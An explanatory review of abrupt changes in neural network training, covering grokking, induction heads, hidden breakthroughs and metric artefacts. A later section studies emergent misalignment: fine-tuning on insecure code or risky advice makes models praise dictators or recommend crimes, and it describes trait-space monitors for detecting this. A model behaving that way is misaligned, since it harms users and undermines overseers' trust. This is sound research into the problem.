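Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. The network trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

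The network soon got every training question right, but its accuracy on the 70% of questions left out of training stayed low. Around epoch 10,000, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported such delayed jumps in 2022, called them grokking.

After the jump, the network treats numbers as angles, much as some language models place numbers on circles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers combine these with the values for b to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b). The final matrices then score every possible answer c by

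cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

For a given c, this is a weighted sum of two numbers the network has already computed. It equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.

One frequency isn't enough to clearly separate the right answer from every wrong one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 is 8 × 14 = 112 steps around a circle of 113, which is almost a full turn. Its cosine is therefore 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network adds up the cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only 1.4.

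Two interventions support this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry these cosines and sines, the loss fell by half. When they removed those ten directions instead, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing (4.73). Most neurons also respond to a single frequency, so the network is fairly modular, with neurons grouped by frequency rather than by particular sums.

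### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while a mechanism forms. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits. It falls as the trigonometric algorithm becomes able to do the task alone. The excluded loss is the loss on training questions when those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

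| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit therefore forms over about 8,000 epochs while the test loss barely changes. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every step, and during cleanup it removes the memorised answers that the network no longer needs.

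Test performance can lag behind the development of the trigonometric circuit, as a simplified example shows. On a question the network hasn't seen, the memorising parts give arbitrary scores. Suppose they add 10 to the logit of a wrong answer, while the circuit adds 8 to that of the right one. If all other answers have negligible probability, the right answer has a probability of 12%. If the 10 then shrinks to 6 and the 8 grows to 9, the probability rises to 95%. On training questions, the memorising parts and the circuit both give the right answer the highest score, so accuracy is perfect throughout.

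No change in this network is instantaneous, and the circuit forms slowly even though the behaviour changes quickly. The internal changes speed up during cleanup, when the sum of the squared weights falls much faster than before and the weights quickly become concentrated on a few frequencies. Even so, cleanup lasts 4,600 epochs, more than half as long as circuit formation, so the change in behaviour looks sudden partly because the whole run is so long.

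Researchers can calculate the progress measures only after training, because the calculation requires the five key frequencies, which they learn from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say that they can't predict when the jump will happen.

### Memorising and generalising

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Weight decay favours whichever circuit gets the same result with smaller weights. Suppose memorising needs one unit of weight per training question and the trigonometric circuit needs 2,000 units in total. Weight decay would then favour the trigonometric circuit when there are 3,830 training questions, but memorising when there are 1,000.

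This account predicts that a grokked network will go back to memorising if researchers continue training it on a small enough set of questions. Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed this "ungrokking", as well as a predicted "semi-grokking", in which the network ends up generalising only partly. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation, which fits the account, but other researchers have argued that explicit regularisation isn't always necessary.

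The delay and the sharpness have different causes. When Nanda and colleagues trained the network on enough data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after some number of epochs.

Grokking also occurs in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image-generating model that does modular addition with pictures, again using periodic features and trigonometric identities. But in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), grokking weakened as the count of numbers to add rose from two to five. Language models also train on far more data than these networks and see each example far fewer times. Barez and colleagues conclude that no study has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

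### Induction heads

Ordinary language models go through at least one well-documented sudden change. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form within a short window.

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it. At the later "Mrs", the second head, which is the induction head, uses this record to attend to "Dursley" and raises the logit for "Dursley". The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences.

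Induction heads may explain much of in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues define as a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically assigns the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. For large models, the rise takes up perhaps 1% to 2% of training.

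Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a small bump there. Some predictions got worse, which the average loss doesn't show. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

That two things appear together doesn't show that one causes the other, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. A normal one-layer transformer can't form an induction head and never showed the large rise in in-context learning. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key vector with that of the token before it:

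new keyⱼ = s·keyⱼ + (1 − s)·keyⱼ₋₁

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. This does the job of the first of the two heads. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models without MLP blocks, ablations also indicated that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 checkpoints of each. They also point out that models might learn a general ability to combine layers during this window, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. A constant difference of 0.4 doesn't show that the mechanism stays the same afterwards, because the loss on the 50th token keeps improving.

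### How small steps produce a sudden change

Induction heads seem to form quickly, unlike the circuit in grokking, which formed slowly before the behaviour changed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe the training of a small transformer. Three of them grow much larger than the rest and together make up an induction head, and the loss drops as they grow. When the researchers restricted training to these three numbers, the head emerged in much the same way, but slightly sooner.

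An induction head needs all its parts to work, so its strength behaves somewhat like a product. Suppose the strength is αβγ, all three start at 0.1, and training pushes the strength up. The gradient for α is βγ, which is tiny while β and γ are small. By symmetry, all three have the same value x, which grows at a rate of x²:

x(t) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.1t)

The strength x³ is 0.001 at the start, 0.125 at time 8 and 1 at time 9. Most of the growth happens in the last ninth of the time, although the weights change continuously and the training rule never changes. In a real network, growth would level off as the loss approached its minimum. Barez and colleagues describe related theory in which training moves slowly past a series of nearly flat regions of the loss, and the network improves rapidly between them.

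Gradual changes can also add up to a sharp one. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies a small transformer that has to choose the right label from two in its context. For a while it picks one at random, and then its loss suddenly drops to almost zero as induction heads form. But according to Barez and colleagues, many of the heads develop gradually, and their contributions largely add up.

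For example, suppose that each head's contribution to the correct label's logit rises steadily from 0 to 2 over 1,000 steps. With one head, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 in that time. With ten heads, the total contribution reaches 2 after 100 steps, so the same drop in loss takes a tenth of the time.

### Hidden breakthroughs

Induction heads show up in the loss curve because they affect predictions throughout a text. Smaller changes could easily go unnoticed in the average loss. If a network learned 1,000 equally important skills, each suddenly but at evenly spaced times, its average loss would fall in almost a straight line.

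Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes by splitting the loss in two ways. They tracked every example separately, and they divided each change in its loss among directions in weight space. If the weights move by Δθ, the part of the change in example x's loss that belongs to direction b is approximately

(b·∇L(x)) (b·Δθ)

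They added a second-order correction because they chose directions in which the loss has high curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives a "projected loss" for each example and direction. They then grouped examples whose projected losses followed similar curves.

The first test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions (ones, tens and so on). It didn't separate the cases in which the model has to carry a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. With projected losses, they made up 97% of the best group. This is the highest share among many groups, but one of the two most important directions already gave a group with 90%.

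They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several projected losses changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same examples changed smoothly.

These results are good evidence that a smooth loss can hide interpretable structure, but weaker evidence that abilities appear suddenly, because a projected loss can jump without the model's predictions improving. If an example's loss falls by 0.5 along one direction and rises by 0.5 along another at the same step, both curves jump, but the model predicts the example exactly as well as before. Such opposing changes were common. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded the examples whose projected loss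 rose over training, which removed an average of 47% of the tokens in the addition task and 53% in the English one.

Their numerical definition places a breakthrough at the point where a curve bends most. Every curve has such a point, so the definition doesn't measure abruptness either. They call the breakthrough hidden if this point comes after the average loss has levelled off. By this definition, 35.5% of the groups in the addition task had hidden breakthroughs, compared with none for ordinary loss curves. The evidence that the curves bend suddenly comes from the plots, since this percentage depends only on when they bend most.

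The method also relies on the linearity assumption, this time for weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that each of their directions could contain several concepts in superposition. They needed very frequent checkpoints, which may be impractical for large models.

### A synchronised change in a small transformer

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a more visible change. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated text, split it into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

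Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics changed together, although the loss stayed smooth. The average length of correct words began to rise steeply, from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Hong and Hong also counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for rare events scattered at random. It started near 1 and ended well below 1 for correct words, and started well below 1 and ended near 1 for incorrect words.

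They argue that an artefact of measurement couldn't make so many independent statistics change at once. But the statistics aren't independent. If each word is correct with probability p, regardless of the others, the ratio is

21p(1 − p) / 21p = 1 − p

for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The reversal therefore needs no reorganisation beyond a rise in the share of correct words. This doesn't explain everything they saw, such as the peak in incorrect words or a brief return of the ratio towards 1.

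The way they generated text could also have made the change more abrupt. By default, the model always chose the most likely next character. If the probability of "u" after "yo" rises from 49% to 51% and that of a space falls from 51% to 49%, the output switches from always "yo" to always "you". Hong and Hong didn't examine the model's internals, and they say that how their statistics relate to its representations remains an open question. They tested one architecture on one dataset.

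### Jumps that come from the metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones have, such as some kinds of arithmetic. They compared separately trained models rather than checkpoints of one run, but their findings raise the same question about smoothness. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps.

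Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 2.8% | 35% | 90% |
| Loss on the whole answer | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

If we score only whole answers, the ability seems almost absent at 70% per-token accuracy and then appears quickly. The per-token accuracy and the loss show that the model was improving all along. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted reported emergent abilities with continuous metrics and found that most of the curves were smooth, though they allowed that some jumps might be real.

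Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some cases but cite several later studies that also found sharp changes in continuous metrics. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) also describes work suggesting that researchers should compare models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On this view, performance on a hard task stays at chance until the loss is low enough, whether through more parameters or more training.

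The sudden change in behaviour in grokking is not just an artefact of a discontinuous metric, because the test loss, which is continuous, also drops sharply. The case for induction heads is stronger, because two continuous measures change in the same window of training. One is the measure of in-context learning, which is a difference between two losses, and the other is the induction head score, which is calculated from attention weights. Barez and colleagues describe a third case, in models that learn to fill in masked words. Attention patterns that follow grammatical structure emerged during a sharp drop in loss, before the models improved on a grammar test, and suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement.

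Hong and Hong say the objection doesn't apply to their statistics because these are continuous. But all the statistics are calculated by judging each word as either correct or incorrect, so they need a further check, such as the probability the model gives to whole words at each checkpoint. The hidden breakthroughs were found with a continuous measure, and Barez and colleagues count them as evidence against the objection. But the abrupt changes are mostly in projected losses, which are weak evidence of whether the model's behaviour jumps.

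### Can a jump be predicted?

A sudden change can be predictable. Induction heads formed at about the same number of training tokens in models of very different sizes, so researchers could have used a small training run to estimate when a larger model would change. But with grokking, even a detailed understanding of the circuit didn't let researchers predict when the jump would come.

Barez and colleagues report a method that uses small models to forecast emergent abilities. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability to do it appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, researchers could predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

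Internal measurements might also give some warning. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, the attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before recall itself improved. But in nearly all such work, researchers identified the relevant structure in a finished model before searching for it in earlier checkpoints. During a new training run, they wouldn't know what to look for.

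## Emergent misalignment: a disputed jump during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 answers to coding requests, whose code contained hidden security flaws. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the flaws alone don't explain it.

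How often emergent misalignment occurs depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

The broad effect is a problem for modularity. If separate parts of a network handled code, medicine and moral questions, training on bad code should leave the other two alone. But a broad effect can be perfectly smooth. Let M measure how strongly a model favours misaligned answers to some unrelated question, and let L be the loss on the bad code. One small training step with step size η changes M by about

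ΔM ≈ −η ∇M·∇L

If this is positive for many unrelated questions, thousands of small steps can add up to broad misbehaviour without a jump. The misbehaviour challenges the smoothness assumption only if it also appears suddenly.

### One adapter and a short window

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a sudden change in a deliberately simple setting, in which they fine-tuned models through a single rank-1 adapter. A rank-1 adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds one vector b to its output, in an amount that depends on the dot product of the input x with another vector a. Training changes only a and b:

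output = Wx + α(a·x)b

where α is a fixed scaling factor. Everything the fine-tuning adds to the model lies along b, so researchers can follow one direction through training instead of millions of weights.

In the speculative essay *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Truong (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found a phase transition in models of several families and sizes. The direction for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps, and the change was visible in both the adapter's weights and the model's behaviour.

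They measured how sharply the adapter's path turned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the calculation. Let v be one of the adapter's vectors at step t. Subtract it from the same vector five steps later and five steps earlier, and take the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

cos(v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − v₍ₜ₎, v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − v₍ₜ₎)

On a straight path, the differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1, so a sudden turn appears as a spike.

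Noise can produce a spike too. Suppose the vector moves by (3, 1) in one five-step stretch and by (3, −1) in the next. The measure is −0.8, close to its value for a straight line. If the movements are (1, 1) and (1, −1), it is 0. The sideways jitter is the same in both cases, but the forward movement is slower in the second. For this reason, Rao and colleagues leave out movements shorter than 0.0035, but this removes only the smallest ones.

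### Behaviour after the gradient peak

Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied when the behaviour changes, using order parameters based on properties of a model's answers that can be stated in plain English, such as how aligned the answers are. In physics, an order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes two phases, as magnetisation distinguishes magnetised iron from iron too hot to stay magnetised. According to Truong, Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in the size of the gradient, so the peak could serve as an early warning.

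Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, add that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and worsened last, after style and persona. Truong describes the order parameters as changing at the same time, so the two summaries don't fully agree. If the 3% figure is right, the gradient peak may mostly reflect the model learning a new style of answer. Misaligned behaviour would then appear after the peak even if nothing related to misalignment had happened at the peak.

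### A search for the same transition

In July 2026 Rao and colleagues reported that they could reproduce the misalignment but not a consistent internal transition. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a rank-1 adapter like Turner and colleagues' and separately with a rank-32 adapter, which can change the model in many more ways. They used 6,000 questions about finance, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained in three phases, either risky, safe and risky again or safe, risky and safe again, whereas the earlier work followed a single change from aligned to misaligned.

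To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Training on risky data misaligned the model with both adapters. Training on about 40 safe examples then seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of risky data didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky data did misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

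This control corrects a mistaken conclusion about how long the effect of training on safe answers lasts. It has little bearing on the original jump, because the first risky phase starts from the ordinary model, before it has been trained on any safe answers.

The evidence against an internal transition comes from the rotation measure. With the rank-1 adapter, this measure spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase. In later phases it rose and fell in waves, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the gradient in the rank-32 run also spiked near step 200, but Rao and colleagues call that spike spurious. They conclude that neither signal reliably coincides with changes in behaviour.

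The comparison behind this conclusion is flawed because the rotation spike comes from the rank-1 run and the misalignment scores come from the rank-32 run. The later phases also test something different from the first. Suppose the first risky phase ends with b = (2, 0). Safe training could shrink b to (0.5, 0), and more risky training could stretch it back to (2, 0). The model's behaviour could change both times without b changing direction. A spike only in the first phase is therefore compatible with what Turner and colleagues reported. The study does show that the rotation measure can't serve as a general detector of misalignment.

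### Early, late or gradual

Other studies from 2026 disagree about when misalignment begins. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so with both random seeds, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. In the affected runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. When trained on bad medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned after learning only about 39% of the task.

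In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment barely changed for the first 8 of 40 steps and then fell sharply, which looks like a jump. But the timing varied even between two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in their seed, with the last safe checkpoints at steps 24 and 12. The method also tends to make a gradual change seem to start late, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted misalignment only once the difference between the two copies was statistically significant. If the difference grew by 0.05 points per step and the test could detect only differences of at least 1 point, misalignment would seem to begin at step 20.

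Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual pattern. In most of their runs, misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss on the training data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't produce a model with the same loss and clearly better alignment. This is evidence against a jump at a critical loss, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump over the course of training. They report that the loss sometimes drops quickly and then levels off, and misalignment that followed the loss would rise quickly and then level off too.

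Nadaf's results suggest that some of the change comes very early. Nadaf used a continuous measure, the average log-probability of fixed misaligned answers minus that of fixed aligned ones. Nadaf then used the first training step to predict how much this margin would move on each question. The predictions correlated with the actual movements at 0.77 to 0.80, and the predicted part was about as large at step 20 as at step 375. However, most of the predicted part was common to insecure code and the security-course version. Nadaf's fine-tuned models also failed to reproduce the original contrast. They gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the security-course version.

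The usual scoring rule, which counts answers scoring below 30 as misaligned, can turn a gradual change into an apparent jump, as in the dispute over emergent abilities. Suppose alignment scores have a standard deviation of 10 and their average falls steadily from 60 to 20 over 400 steps. The share below 30 is then 2% after 100 steps, 16% after 200, 50% after 300 and 84% at the end. Real judges make this distortion worse. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

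### An internal signal that follows behaviour

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found an internal measurement that tracks misalignment. They computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A monitor trained on four datasets then estimated the misalignment rate on three others. It missed four of the 217 checkpoints with a rate above 6% and raised false alarms on five of the other 251.

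The monitor gave little warning. In 24 runs that became misaligned, it responded before the rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. This timing gives no sign of an internal change well before the change in behaviour, though there could be one that the seven directions don't capture.

Much of the movement was also unrelated to misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues trained the same models on dangerous and harmless answers to identical questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did. Across the four models, the harmless answers produced misalignment rates of at most 0.46%, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the dangerous ones. Without a matched harmless run, a sudden movement inside a model during fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of misalignment.

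### One direction and many kinds of misbehaviour

Truong also reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar linear representations of misalignment in models trained on different bad data. If adding one direction causes broad misbehaviour and removing it restores good behaviour, that supports linearity. It also counts against modules organised by topic, since the same direction affects answers about medicine, money and politics. It counts against smoothness only if a small movement along the direction has a disproportionately large effect.

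Nadaf tested a small subspace instead of a single direction. Nadaf found it by comparing a model's activations on identical text under instructions that described the speaker as reckless or as cautious. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no such effect. Adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing it also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention didn't separate the narrow effect from the broad one.

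One reason may be that the broad solution is easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites later work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on one task. Blocking a few internal features may not prevent broad misalignment for long. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining selected features prevented it for one pass through the data, but it returned with further training.

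A single direction may also explain less than the overall rates suggest. Two of Nghiem and colleagues' LLaMA runs had moved equally far along the main axis of change, but their misalignment rates were 4.0% and 29.2%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

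### How to test for a real jump

A decisive experiment would use several models and many random seeds, and save the rank-1 adapter at every step around the suspected transition. Each run would have a control trained on the same questions with harmless answers of the same length. The main measure would be continuous, like Nadaf's margin, and taken on hundreds of unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used a similar measure to compare three fine-tuned models with the original, and the preference for misaligned answers rose on nine of ten validation pairs in each. But one of the three models had written the answers, which could favour models trained in a similar way, so a new experiment should take its answers from a separate source.

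If the jump is real, most of the rise in the margin should occur within a few steps in nearly every run, when the adapter's path turns, and the controls should show no such rise. If the margin rises steadily while the misalignment rate jumps, the scoring rule produced the jump.

A further intervention could test whether the turn causes the misalignment. Researchers could scale up the adapter from just before the turn to match the size of the one from just after. If the scaled-up adapter makes the model misaligned while its answers stay coherent, the direction had already formed and was only too small. If only the later adapter does this, the change of direction matters.
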